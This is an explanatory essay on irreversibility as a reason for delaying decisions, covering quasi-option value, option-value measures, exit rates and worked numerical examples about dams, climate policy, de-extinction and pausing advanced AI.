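# Irreversibility as a Reason for Delay: When the Argument Holds and When It Excuses Inaction

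## The argument and its five premises

An owner who leaves an old forest standing this year can still clear it for farmland next year, but clearing it this year is irreversible. Trees may grow back, but the new forest will differ from the old one. Suppose the owner has a fair idea of what crops would earn, little idea of what the forest is worth, and a survey of its species due within the year. The sensible choice is to wait for the survey. Except for the survey, this example comes from *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD manual on weighing the costs and benefits of environmental decisions.

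The advice rests on a general argument. If one course is reversible and the other is not, and the decision-maker will know more later, they should take the reversible course for now. People use this argument in medicine, public health and environmental protection, and Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies it to antibiotics, genetically modified food, avian flu and climate change. People who want to slow the development of advanced AI now use it too.

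It sounds like common sense, and that makes it easy to overlook how much it assumes. The argument needs five premises:

1. One of the outcomes is irreversible: nobody can undo it, or nobody can undo it in time or cheaply enough to help those affected.
2. Waiting keeps both courses open.
3. Waiting brings information that could change the choice.
4. Someone will be able and willing to act on that information.
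5. The wait costs less than the information is worth.

Irreversibility by itself can justify turning down a project that passes a cost-benefit test today. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) asked whether the United States should dam Hells Canyon on the Snake River. They argued that there would be little to dispute if engineers could restore the gorge afterwards. In their model, a planner can expand the developed area but never shrink it. A planner who ignores this restriction builds whenever today's benefits exceed today's costs, but one who accounts for it stops building earlier if some of the wilderness will later be worth more than the development that replaced it.

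The model does not include learning, however, because the planner never revises the forecast. Fisher and colleagues expected the dam's power to lose value as newer plants elsewhere made electricity more cheaply, and the canyon to gain value as population, incomes and the taste for outdoor recreation grew. On those assumptions, they concluded that the dam should be built immediately or not at all. Waiting would not help, because the case for the dam would only weaken with time. In a case like this, irreversibility supports restraint, but it supports delay only if the planner might learn something by waiting.

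Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, added the prospect of learning more. "Quasi-option value" is economists' term for the value of the information gained by waiting, provided nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. Waiting has this value only if the information arrives and could change the decision. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing where nobody can resolve the ignorance. Delay also gains nothing if, for example, the forest would be worth more than the farm even after the worst survey result, because the owner should keep the forest whatever the survey finds.

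Half of the second premise is nearly automatic, which makes the whole premise look safer than it is. An owner who waits a year preserves the forest for that year, and so can always go on to preserve it afterwards. In the OECD's model, waiting therefore never does worse than a promise to preserve the forest for ever. The other half needs checking, because the owner can still choose to farm next year only if the buyer, the loan and the soil are still there. The simple two-period example assumes that they are.

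With a private forest, the person who reads the survey also makes the decision. Public decisions seldom work like that, which is why the fourth premise matters. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) models when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. In one version of the model, nobody knows at the start how dangerous the system is, and tests become available as safety work goes on. The best plan is then to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing the tests and hold back if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. Bostrom adds that the value of the tests depends on whether decision-makers are "willing and able" to let the results settle the matter. A government gains nothing by testing first if it will launch, or refuse to launch, whatever the tests show.

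The fifth premise is a comparison, and it is usually the hardest to quantify. While the owner waits, the farm earns nothing. On a larger scale, people may die during the delay. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and argues that forgoing superintelligence is itself risky.

Even if one of the premises fails, the irreversible step may still be a bad idea. Sunstein distinguishes two things people mean when they call a loss irreversible. They may mean that it is valuable to stay flexible while the future is uncertain, or that the loss is unique, so nothing else makes up for it. Someone who thinks Hells Canyon has no substitute can oppose the dam permanently without any premise about learning. But that is an argument for refusing, which needs a different defence from an argument for waiting.

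### Where the idea comes from

Environmental law addressed irreversibility slightly before economists did. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. The older wording, preserved in the Department of Energy's *42 U.S. Code § 4332* (2015), requires the statement to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the project would involve. Agencies must disclose these commitments, but the clause does not forbid them. The current text, in a copy from the Department of Energy (2025), narrows the clause to federal resources. It also requires agencies to analyse the environmental harm that could follow from *not* going ahead, which the older clause on alternatives did not spell out. The best-known use of the idea in international policy, in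 the Rio Declaration of 1992, concerns when uncertainty may justify postponing protection.

People in business usually take their terms for this distinction from Jeff Bezos's letter to Amazon shareholders for 2015, which divides decisions into "one-way doors" and "two-way doors". A one-way door is a decision that nobody can reverse, and Bezos wanted such decisions made slowly and after wide consultation. He wanted individuals or small groups to make two-way door decisions quickly. Amazon's 2024 letter repeats the distinction but describes a one-way door more loosely, as "quite difficult (if not impossible)" to go back through.

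People often quote the phrase in support of caution, but Bezos's main worry in the letter was that large organisations use the slow procedure for nearly everything and so stop inventing. He mentioned the opposite mistake in a footnote, saying that companies that habitually rush through one-way doors go extinct before they get large, so one rarely sees them. That attitude is reasonable in a market, where other firms survive to carry on, but it transfers badly to a decision that affects everyone at once, because nobody is left unaffected.

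The literature on humanity's long-term future is about decisions of that kind. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays to technology could in theory be worth accepting if they lowered the risk of existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential, either by extinction or by a lasting condition far below what was possible. That definition is not settled, and *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses, among other things, whether to define the term by lost potential or by lost expected value. The choice matters for arguments about delay. If an event left a splendid future possible but very unlikely, most of the expected value would be lost even though the potential, strictly speaking, would remain.

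### Words for halts and for lasting conditions

A delay is any postponement of a step that someone might still take. A pause is a halt of stated or short length. A moratorium lasts until some condition is met, and a ban has no planned end. Ordinary usage is looser, and real proposals may not fit any one definition. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay. On that reading, their proposal is worded as a ban but its purpose is closer to a moratorium, so anyone judging it has to decide whether to judge the wording or the purpose.

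Lock-in is a condition that, once reached, maintains itself for a very long time, such as rule by a world government that nobody could remove. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but permanently stops developing, technologically or economically. Critics of long halts fear that a halt could itself lead to such stagnation.

Bostrom declines to define superintelligence precisely, because he holds that his argument does not depend on exactly where the line falls. That is reasonable for a model, but a treaty or statute would have to specify the line.

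### Two meanings of "inaction"

The argument seems to favour doing nothing for now, but "doing nothing" can mean either not building something, such as a dam or a new kind of AI, or not regulating something that other people are building. Advocates have used the argument for both, and the two can have opposite effects.

American spaceflight law is a clear example of the second. Since 2004, Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft, as the FAA's *Human Space Flight* explains. Congress wanted to let a young industry develop with less regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. Customers fly on informed consent, so the operator must tell them that the flight is risky and that the government has not certified the craft.

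A defender of this arrangement could draw much support from the five premises, arguing that Congress can always allow rules later, that experience of flying will make those rules better, and that a firm bankrupted by bad early rules may never recover. A critic could reply that delay also risks irreversible harm, because passengers may die in accidents, whereas an agency can amend or withdraw a rule.

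Waiting leaves the owner's forest standing, but a regulator who waits lets the industry keep building and flying. Not regulating is therefore reversible only as long as the unregulated activity does nothing irreversible in the meantime. With superintelligence, the two kinds of inaction conflict directly. Some people want nobody to build it until more is known, and others want nobody to legislate until more is known, which would let the building continue.

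### Waiting that closes options, and waiting without end

The spaceflight dispute already suggests one challenge to the second premise: waiting may close options as well as keep them open. Climate policy is the standard example. Some people have argued for postponing emissions controls because the science is advancing quickly and nobody can recover money already spent on controls. The OECD chapter replies that warming and the damage it does continue during the postponement, so there are "two irreversibilities here". When both acting and waiting can cause irreversible losses, irreversibility alone is not a reason to prefer either. Choosing between them requires estimating how large and how likely each loss would be.

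Bostrom raises the same difficulty for AI. He lists ways a pause could go wrong, including a brief moratorium that becomes a permanent ban without anyone having chosen one, and a halt during which hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that lifting it leads to a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. Because he gives no probabilities, his list shows that a pause does not automatically keep both courses open, but not that it usually fails to.

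The other challenge is that people can always say "wait until we know more", because there is always more to know, however long we have waited. They can use this to prolong a halt or to excuse not having one. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher about forecasts of human-level AI, discusses several errors, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

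The bar on spaceflight rules has had this history. It is officially called a moratorium, but it began as a pause in the sense above, with an eight-year term due to end in 2012. Congress has extended it several times. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* reports that in 2023 the FAA indicated it could publish a final rule in about five years if the moratorium was not extended again. Major industry groups wanted it to last until the industry had matured, had a base of shared safety knowledge and had made more progress towards voluntary standards. None of these conditions has an obvious point of completion, and all of them depend heavily on the firms that benefit from the delay. In December 2024 Congress moved the expiry date from the start of 2025 to January 1, 2028.

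The natural remedy is an exit condition, meaning a stated finding, date or event that ends the delay. The spaceflight law had one from the beginning, but it was a date that Congress kept changing.

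## What makes an outcome irreversible

The argument's first premise is that one of the outcomes is irreversible. In one sense every outcome is, because nobody can get back time that has passed. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis one afternoon when he could have worked, and who will never have that afternoon again. Delay causes such losses too. If a government holds up an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody can use its oil during those years, whatever the government decides later. If all such losses counted, every course of action would be irreversible, and the premise would give no reason to prefer one to another.

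The word "irreversible" therefore needs a criterion. Sunstein traces part of the difficulty to how people describe an act. If a government builds a highway in May, nothing else will happen on that land in May. The decision is final in that sense, but the government can still tear up the road later. Any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough. A useful description identifies what people object to, which for a highway's opponents is not the loss of other uses of the land in May.

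In *Irreversible loss*, Spiekermann (2022) also answers the objection that the concept is empty because all processes are irreversible. He gives three reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses: doing so keeps options open while the future is uncertain, people have reason to care that certain goods outlast them, and present generations may owe it to later ones. Only the first depends on uncertainty, so the other two support refusing the loss altogether.

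### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility, the loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique, come from different disciplines. Economists who write about investment call a cost irreversible, or "sunk", if the investor cannot recover it, as with spending on advertising. Buying vans or office computers is partly irreversible, because their resale price is usually well below what the firm paid, whereas buying bonds is reversible. Irreversibility in this sense can be measured. Suppose a van costs £30,000 new and £20,000 second-hand. Then £10,000 of the purchase is irreversible, and a buyer who will know next month how many vans the business needs has a reason to wait.

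The other conception comes from environmental ethics. People who call the loss of a species irreversible mean that nothing else is the same kind of thing and that money is the wrong measure of its value, not just that the loss would be very expensive to make good. Sunstein borrows the political theorist Robert Goodin's example of a wild river, which people may value for its origins and history, so that an artificial watercourse would not replace it. Sunstein adds that a unique thing is not infinitely valuable. People will pay only a limited amount to protect an endangered species, and they take some precautions for their children but not every possible one.

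The two conceptions lead to different advice. Lost flexibility justifies paying a premium for the reversible course, and economists can estimate that premium when they have the data. There is no such formula for uniqueness, so someone who refuses to treat the loss of something unique as an ordinary cost must still decide how much to give up to prevent it. Sunstein thinks flexibility best fits climate change and uniqueness best fits the extinction of species, but extinction can also reduce flexibility, because a species that nobody has studied may turn out to be useful.

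### What to ask about a loss

Scientists often use the word "irreversible" without defining it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened 996 articles and found 91 that made substantive use of either concept. About three quarters of those gave no definition. Buhr and colleagues distinguish a relative sense, in which a change cannot be reversed on some timescale that matters to people, from a categorical sense, in which it cannot be reversed at all. Extinction is their clearest categorical case. They also list heavy water pollution, which is odd because people have cleaned up some badly polluted rivers.

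"Irreversible" also means different things in different fields. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or partly a value judgement. In thermodynamics, almost every real process is irreversible, including harmless ones such as the cooling of a cup of tea. A doctor who calls damage irreversible usually means that the patient will not recover from it. An advocate who switches between these senses can make a harmless change seem harmful, or make a repair seem impossible when it is only expensive.

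Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree, ranging from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. He uses three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and whether a substitute exists. A decision-maker also needs to know whether reversal is physically possible, who could carry it out, and whether it would come in time for the people harmed.

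A change may be physically reversible even if removing its cause does not reverse it. Fertiliser run-off from farmland can turn a clear lake murky, and the lake may stay murky after farmers cut the run-off to its old level. They may have to cut it much further before the water clears. Ecologists call this hysteresis. Some authors call such a change irreversible even though a bigger effort would undo it. Rosier and colleagues, whose article is included in Buhr and colleagues' review, therefore use a separate term, "permanently irreversible", for the stronger case.

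Outcomes that can be reversed differ in how much reversal costs. Sunstein suggests that reversible and irreversible outcomes may lie on a continuum, since developed land can often return to its original state if someone pays enough. In Verbruggen's account, the cost of revoking an action depends on time. Pulling up a new weed in one garden costs almost nothing, but clearing it from a whole country ten years later may cost more than any government would spend.

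Whether a change is irreversible also depends on how long recovery takes, but people disagree about what to compare that time with. The Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, called a change irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change itself had taken. The Sixth Assessment Report instead requires recovery to take substantially longer than "the time scale of interest". Taken literally, the older definition would cover the loss of a forest that burns down in a week and regrows in eighty years. Under the newer one, the answer can depend on the timescale chosen, since the same loss is irreversible over twenty years but not over several centuries. According to Buhr and colleagues, two of the most influential studies of climate tipping points use a "political"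 horizon of less than 100 years and an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Both IPCC definitions also count only natural recovery, so a change can meet them even if people could undo it.

Whether an outcome is reversed depends on who has the means and the motive to reverse it. A village whose topsoil has washed away may be unable to replace it, although a national government could. Sometimes those in charge have the means and still do nothing. Sunstein discusses *Sierra Club v. Marsh*, a 1989 case about whether courts should stop projects that officials approved without properly studying the environmental effects. Judge Stephen Breyer observed that decision-makers may have a deep psychological reluctance to tear down a finished project. An agency could still cancel a project that is nearly complete, but it is less likely to do so than when work has just begun, and a study that arrives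 that late may change nothing.

Whether one thing can substitute for another is partly a matter of values. As Verbruggen points out, it depends on how much weight someone gives to a thing's strict identity and how much to its function. An insurer can replace a stolen wedding ring with one from the same jeweller, but only some owners will be satisfied. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. This is awkward for courts and regulators, which have to decide without knowing.

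Finally, a recovery may come too late for the people who needed it. A fishing ground that recovers after sixty years will benefit other people, but not the crews who lost their living. Similarly, if air pollution kills 200 people a year, cleaning the air later does not help those who have already died. It is therefore a mistake to ask only whether a condition can be reversed and ignore the permanent losses that occur while it lasts.

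### The exit rate

For conditions that last, such as a form of government or a depleted fishery, a single number captures much of what the word "irreversible" blurs. The exit rate is the chance per year that the condition ends. Suppose that a regime has a constant 1 per cent chance of ending each year. Its average duration is one divided by the rate, which is 100 years. Its chance of surviving a given number of years is 0.99 multiplied by itself that many times, so it has about even odds of lasting 69 years and a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. The same arithmetic gives very different results for other rates:

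| Exit rate per year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 years | 0.6% | practically none |
| 1% | 100 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% |
| 0 | for ever | 100% | 100% |

A condition will eventually end if its chance of ending each year is constant and above zero. Most political and economic conditions have some chance of ending, but human extinction has none, so it is irreversible.

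A condition can have a low exit rate without being hard to end. A country may keep the same inheritance law for three hundred years because people like it, even though its parliament could repeal the law in an afternoon. If nobody has tried to end a condition, its history is poor evidence of how hard it would be to end. The exit rate also leaves out losses that outlast the condition, such as the deaths of people killed by a dictatorship that later falls.

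Philosophers have applied the same arithmetic to the good effects of an action, asking how long they last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney examines longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. A natural objection is that nobody can predict such effects. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Tarsney compares spending $1 million on public health work in the developing world, which yields an expected 10,000 extra years of healthy life, with spending it on pandemic prevention research in the hope of averting an existential catastrophe. The value of the research depends heavily on how long the difference it makes would last.

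Tarsney describes two types of event that would end that difference, which he calls "exogenous nullifying events". A negative event later destroys what the research saved, as when humanity survives one pandemic but dies out in another catastrophe. A positive event brings about the good state even though the research failed, for instance if another intelligent species evolved after human extinction and built a civilisation. He multiplies the value civilisation would have at each future date by the chance that no such event has happened by then, and adds up the results. The total depends on whether the growth of civilisation raises the value of later dates faster than nullifying events lower it.

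In a talk on the paper, Tarsney says that longtermism mostly passes the test in his model. But he adds that the expected value of trying to influence the far future may come largely from very small probabilities of astronomical payoffs, and it is unclear how a decision-maker should respond to those.

For the first premise, this means that an exit rate of zero does not make a loss infinite. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year from causes nobody can influence. It can then expect 1,000 more years, all of which extinction today would take away. Under the same background risk, a world dictatorship with an exit rate of 1 per cent a year would last about 91 years on average, so extinction would take away roughly eleven times as many years as the dictatorship would spoil. If the background risk were 1 per cent a year, extinction would take away 100 years and the dictatorship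 would spoil about 50. The more dangerous the future is for other reasons, the less it matters whether a particular exit rate is zero or just low. These figures treat all years as equally valuable, but in Tarsney's model later years can be worth much more.

### Hard cases

Several outcomes that people call irreversible give quite different answers to the six questions. The exit rates here are rough judgements, not measurements.

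| Outcome | Could anyone reverse it? | Who, at what cost and how fast? | Is there a substitute? | Would those harmed live to see it? | Exit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Nobody would be left to try | Perhaps another intelligent species, but not humanity | No | Zero |
| Loss of a species | Not strictly; a laboratory might make a close copy | Specialists, at high cost, if usable DNA survives | Perhaps for its ecological role | The last animals would not; people might | Zero, unless a copy counts |
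| Carbon dioxide in the air | Yes, in principle | Natural processes, over centuries or longer; states and firms, at high cost | Other means of cooling, for some of the harm | Many would not | Low, but people could raise it |
| Escape of a self-replicating organism | Perhaps at first, probably not after it spreads | Whoever detects it, within a short time | Unlikely | Depends on the organism | Unknown |
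| Publication of an AI model's weights | No, once enough people have copies | Nobody can recall every copy | Defences may limit the harm | Often | About zero for the copies, higher for the danger |
| Durable dictatorship | Yes | Subjects, rivals or foreign states, often at great cost | New institutions, but not for the dead | Some would | Above zero, perhaps only just |
| One person's death | No | Nobody | Others may take over the work, not the person's place | No | Zero |

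De-extinction is an attempt to move the loss of a species out of the categorical class. Scientists can try to clone an animal from preserved cells, or edit the genome of a living relative until the offspring resemble the lost species. A herd of these animals that grazes as the old one did might count as a reversal if function is what matters, but not if identity is, because the herd is a new population that looks like the old one. Even an exact genetic copy would grow up without parents of its own kind, possibly in a habitat that has changed. Better laboratory methods can improve the copy, but people would still have to decide how close it must be to the original to count as a reversal.

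Removing carbon dioxide from the air can reverse the rise in its concentration, but not all of the resulting damage. Natural processes remove the gas slowly, and machines can remove it faster at a price. Kim and colleagues, in one of the articles that Buhr and colleagues reviewed, note that the climate does not immediately return to its initial state even after the gas is successfully removed. A species that died out in the warmer period will not return.

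Mirror bacteria illustrate how quickly an outcome could become irreversible. They are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise them. If one escaped from a laboratory, the first hours might decide whether it could be contained. A population that doubles every day grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so an escape that one team could contain on Monday may be beyond any government's control by the end of the month. A plan to release such an organism and withdraw it if things go badly can work only if someone can detect the problem while containment is still possible.

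Copying also makes it hard to undo the publication of an AI model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A developer can take the file off its own website but not off other people's computers. Some of the resulting harm may still be reversible. If people use the model to find flaws in software, engineers can repair the flaws. If other developers later publish equally capable models, the original release stops making much difference, which resembles a nullifying event in Tarsney's sense. But if someone uses the model to help kill people, neither software repairs nor later releases can undo the deaths.

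The fact that an outcome is irreversible does not establish how severe or how likely it is. One person's death and human extinction are almost equally irreversible, but extinction is far worse and leaves no one to mourn, learn or rebuild. Sunstein gives the example of a lost wisdom tooth, which is gone for good but which hardly anyone minds losing. A financial crisis, by contrast, can impoverish millions of people and still be over within a decade. Irreversible outcomes can also be very unlikely, and people reasonably accept a very small risk of death when they cross a road to buy a coffee. Anyone who argues for delay because an outcome is irreversible still has to show how bad it would be and how probable it is.

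Dictatorship is the hardest case to classify, because nobody knows the exit rate in advance. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new regime probably has an exit rate of 5 per cent a year, but there is a one in ten chance that its rulers have found a way to cut the rate to 0.1 per cent. The regime's expected duration is then 118 years, of which 100 come from the chance that it is the durable kind. If it is still in power after fifty years, the probability that it is durable has risen from 10 to about 58 per cent, since most fragile regimes would have fallen by then. Its subjects would learn whether the outcome was close to irreversible by living under it, too late to inform the decision about whether to risk it.

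## The value of waiting, with numbers

Arrow and Fisher (1974) and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked out how a planner should decide when more information is on its way. A common shortcut in cost-benefit analysis is to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and treat that average as certain. Both papers showed that a planner who does this will take irreversible steps too readily. Henry, whose example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests, called this the "irreversibility effect". The term now refers to the claim that the prospect of learning should make a decision-maker take less of an irreversible action now.

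The case for waiting holds equally for a planner who cares only about averages and is therefore indifferent between a certain £50 and an even chance of £100. A risk-averse person would prefer the certain £50, but the argument does not depend on that preference.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a government can build a dam now, or wait one period and then decide. If it builds now, the dam yields 10 in the first period. In the second period, a dam yields 100 with probability 0.6 or loses 120 with probability 0.4, depending on how badly it damages the river, which nobody yet knows. Nobody can remove a finished dam, and not building yields nothing.

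| Plan | Good case (0.6) | Bad case (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 110 | −110 | 22 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 100 | −120 | 12 |
| Wait, learn which case is true, then choose | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Building now has a positive expected value, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the government waits and learns nothing, it will still build in the second period, because an expected 12 is better than nothing. The delay therefore loses the first period's 10 without any gain.

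Now suppose a study will reveal the true case during the wait. The government then builds only in the good case, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60 and beats building now by 38. The dam is equally irreversible with or without the study, so the study is what makes waiting worthwhile.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove a general result: the prospect of information can strengthen the case for waiting but never weaken it. Building now is worth the same whether or not information arrives, because a government that has already built cannot use it. Waiting is worth at least as much with information as without, because a government that learns the truth can still do what it would have done in ignorance. If X is the uncertain second-period payoff from building and E denotes the average, waiting without learning is worth max(E[X], 0), and waiting with learning is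 worth E[max(X, 0)], which is never smaller. The proof assumes an all-or-nothing choice and information that does not come from building itself, and the result can fail without those assumptions.

Waiting is worth 48 more than building now (60 against 12), which equals the expected loss that the study lets the government avoid (0.4 × 120). Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, interprets the value of learning as the average loss in cases where the decision-maker would reverse the decision if they could. The size of the good outcome does not affect this value, because in this example the government collects the benefits whether it builds now or waits. If the dam could yield 1,000 instead of 100, building now would be worth 552 and waiting would be worth 600, so waiting would still be better by 48.

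### Two measures of the gain

Economists measure the gain from waiting in two ways, and people confuse them because both are called "option value". The quasi-option value compares waiting with learning to waiting without it, which gives 60 − 12 = 48. The Dixit-Pindyck option value, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), compares the government's best outcome if it can wait and learn with its best outcome if it must build now or never, which gives 60 − 22 = 38. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that the first is the value of learning once the government has waited, and the second is the net value of waiting when the government will learn. They differ by 10, the first-period income the government gives up by waiting.

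Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two measures were equivalent. He reasoned that postponing has value only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and that the information has value only because they can still postpone. Both points are right, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that the amounts can differ. The terminology is still unsettled, and the OECD chapter uses "quasi-option value" for the net gain, which would be 38 here.

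*What's the Option?*, an earlier working paper by Traeger (2013), gives a decision rule for each measure. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the government waits if the figure is positive and otherwise applies the ordinary cost-benefit test. With the quasi-option value, it must first add the "simple option value", which is the value of being able to build later even without learning anything. In the example this is 12, so the government should build now only if doing so is worth more than 48 + 12 = 60. If the dam yielded 40 in the first period instead of 10, building now would be worth 52, which is more than 48 but less than 60, so a government that left out the 12 would build when it should wait.

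Decision theorists use a related term, the value of information, for how much better someone can do with information than without it, choosing the best plan in each case. Without the study, the government's best plan is to build now, for 22. With it, the best plan is to wait, for 60, so the study is worth 38. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann 1989) showed that the quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information but bounded by it. The value of information is a lower bound. According to Fisher and Hanemann, the quasi-option value is always equal to or greater than it, and here the quasi-option value is 48. This is because the quasi-option value is calculated as if the government would wait with or without the study, even where an uninformed government would do better to build at once.

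A positive quasi-option value therefore does not prove that waiting is right. If the dam yielded 60 in the first period, building now would be worth 72 and waiting with full learning would still be worth 60. The government should then build, even though the quasi-option value would still be 48. A. Myrick Freeman concluded in 1984 that the quasi-option value was not always positive. Fisher and Hanemann replied in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative, while the quasi-option value cannot. They suggested thinking of the quasi-option value as a tax on early development. In the dam example, a government that ignores learning builds now if the first-period income is above zero, but one that expects the study should build now only if it is above 48. They also noted that Arrow and Fisher had never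 claimed that irreversible projects were always wrong. Arrow and Fisher's paper treats irreversibility as reducing a project's benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

### How profitable an investment has to be

In the dam example, waiting gives up only the first period's income. In other cases, it often postpones all the other benefits too. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Investing now gives an average net gain of 1. A decision-maker who waits one period to learn the outcome will invest only in the good case. This raises the average net gain to 1.5, but it comes a period later. Waiting is therefore better only if a benefit next period is worth more than two thirds of the same benefit today.

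Dixit and Pindyck compare an opportunity to invest to a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. A firm that invests uses up its option, so it should count the option's value as part of the cost. By their rule, a firm should invest now only if the project's value exceeds its direct cost by at least the value of keeping the option open.

Fisher gives a simple version of their model, in which a factory makes one item a year for ever. The price will change once, next year, and then stay the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that the factory costs £1,000 and has no running costs, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by half. If the price is £120 today, the factory is worth £1,320, a profit of £320. But a firm that waits a year, and builds only if the price has risen, can expect a profit of about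 £445 in today's money, so it should wait even though building now is profitable. Under the ordinary test, the firm would build at any price above £91, but building at once is best only above about £156, where the factory is worth 1.7 times its cost. If the price could move by only a quarter instead of a half, the factory would need to be worth only about 1.3 times its cost.

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied projects whose costs and benefits change continuously. Their simulations indicated that under "surprisingly reasonable" assumptions it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. That multiple holds only for particular assumptions, and the factory example shows how much it depends on uncertainty about the future.

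There are fewer estimates for environmental decisions. Fisher and Hanemann analysed a partly hypothetical case involving a perennial wild relative of corn found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. If breeders could produce a perennial crop from it, corn would become cheaper to grow, but developing the land would destroy the plant's habitat. They assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit. On their figures, the expected future benefits of development were $3.111 billion, about four times the $0.763 billion from preservation. The option value was still $328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

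Among the other studies the OECD chapter reviews, one on forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. Another surveyed 158 people about improving the water quality of Clear Lake in Iowa. It estimated that, to commit to the improvement now instead of waiting a year to learn more, they would need compensation equal to over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement on average. Because the two studies measured different things and the second was small, they give no basis for a standard premium that an analyst could add to every irreversible decision.

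### How much learning is enough

In the dam example, the study was certain to succeed. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that if it fails, the government knows no more than before and builds. Waiting is worth 60q + 12(1 − q), or 12 + 48q. This exceeds the 22 from building now when q is above 10/48, or about 0.21, so a one in four chance of success would justify waiting but a one in ten chance would not. If q is zero, waiting loses 10, even though the dam is still irreversible.

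A study may also give the wrong answer. Suppose it always reports and is equally likely to be right whichever case is true. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, a government that waits and follows the report can expect 38.4, so it should wait. At 60 per cent, it can expect only 16.8 and should build now. Waiting and building now break even at about 65 per cent. A study that is right 55 per cent of the time is worth nothing, because even after a bad report the government would do better, on average, to build.

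The same arithmetic applies if the government may ignore the study. Suppose the study has an even chance of success, which would normally be more than enough to justify waiting. But there is only a 40 per cent chance that the government would cancel the dam after a bad result, perhaps because it has already promised the electricity to a city. The chance that the study succeeds and the government would act on a bad result is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and waiting is worth 21.6, slightly less than building now. The sums would change if the government might lose the chance to build while it waited.

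Even a perfect study is worthless if no result could change the decision, as with the forest that is worth keeping whatever the survey finds. If the bad case yielded a gain of 5 instead of a loss of 120, building now would be worth 72, and waiting for the study would be worth only 62.

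## When irreversibility does not favour waiting

The dam example had three features that simplified the case for waiting. Only building was irreversible, the government had to choose between a whole dam and none, and the study would produce results whether or not the government built the dam. If any of these features is missing, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to act now.

### When both courses are irreversible

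Climate policy lacks the first feature, because emissions do lasting damage and nobody can recover the money spent on controls. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes this spending as sunk costs and the lasting damage that early controls prevent as "sunk benefits". An ordinary cost-benefit analysis will be biased towards controls if it ignores the sunk costs and against them if it ignores the sunk benefits.

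Suppose, with invented figures, that a country can replace its coal plants now or in ten years, at an unrecoverable cost of 100. Warming is equally likely to prove severe or mild, and in ten years the country will know which. If warming is severe, replacing the plants now prevents damage of 260, but waiting prevents only 160 because of the extra ten years of emissions. If warming is mild, replacing them now prevents damage of 20, and replacing them later is not worth the money.

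The country should act now, because acting has an expected value of 40 and waiting 30. Waiting would avoid wasting 80 if warming is mild but lose 100 if it is severe. If the extra ten years of emissions did lasting damage of 60 instead of 100, the expected value of waiting would rise to 50 and the country should wait, even though both choices would be as irreversible as before. With the original figures, the country should act if the chance of severe warming is above about 44 per cent.

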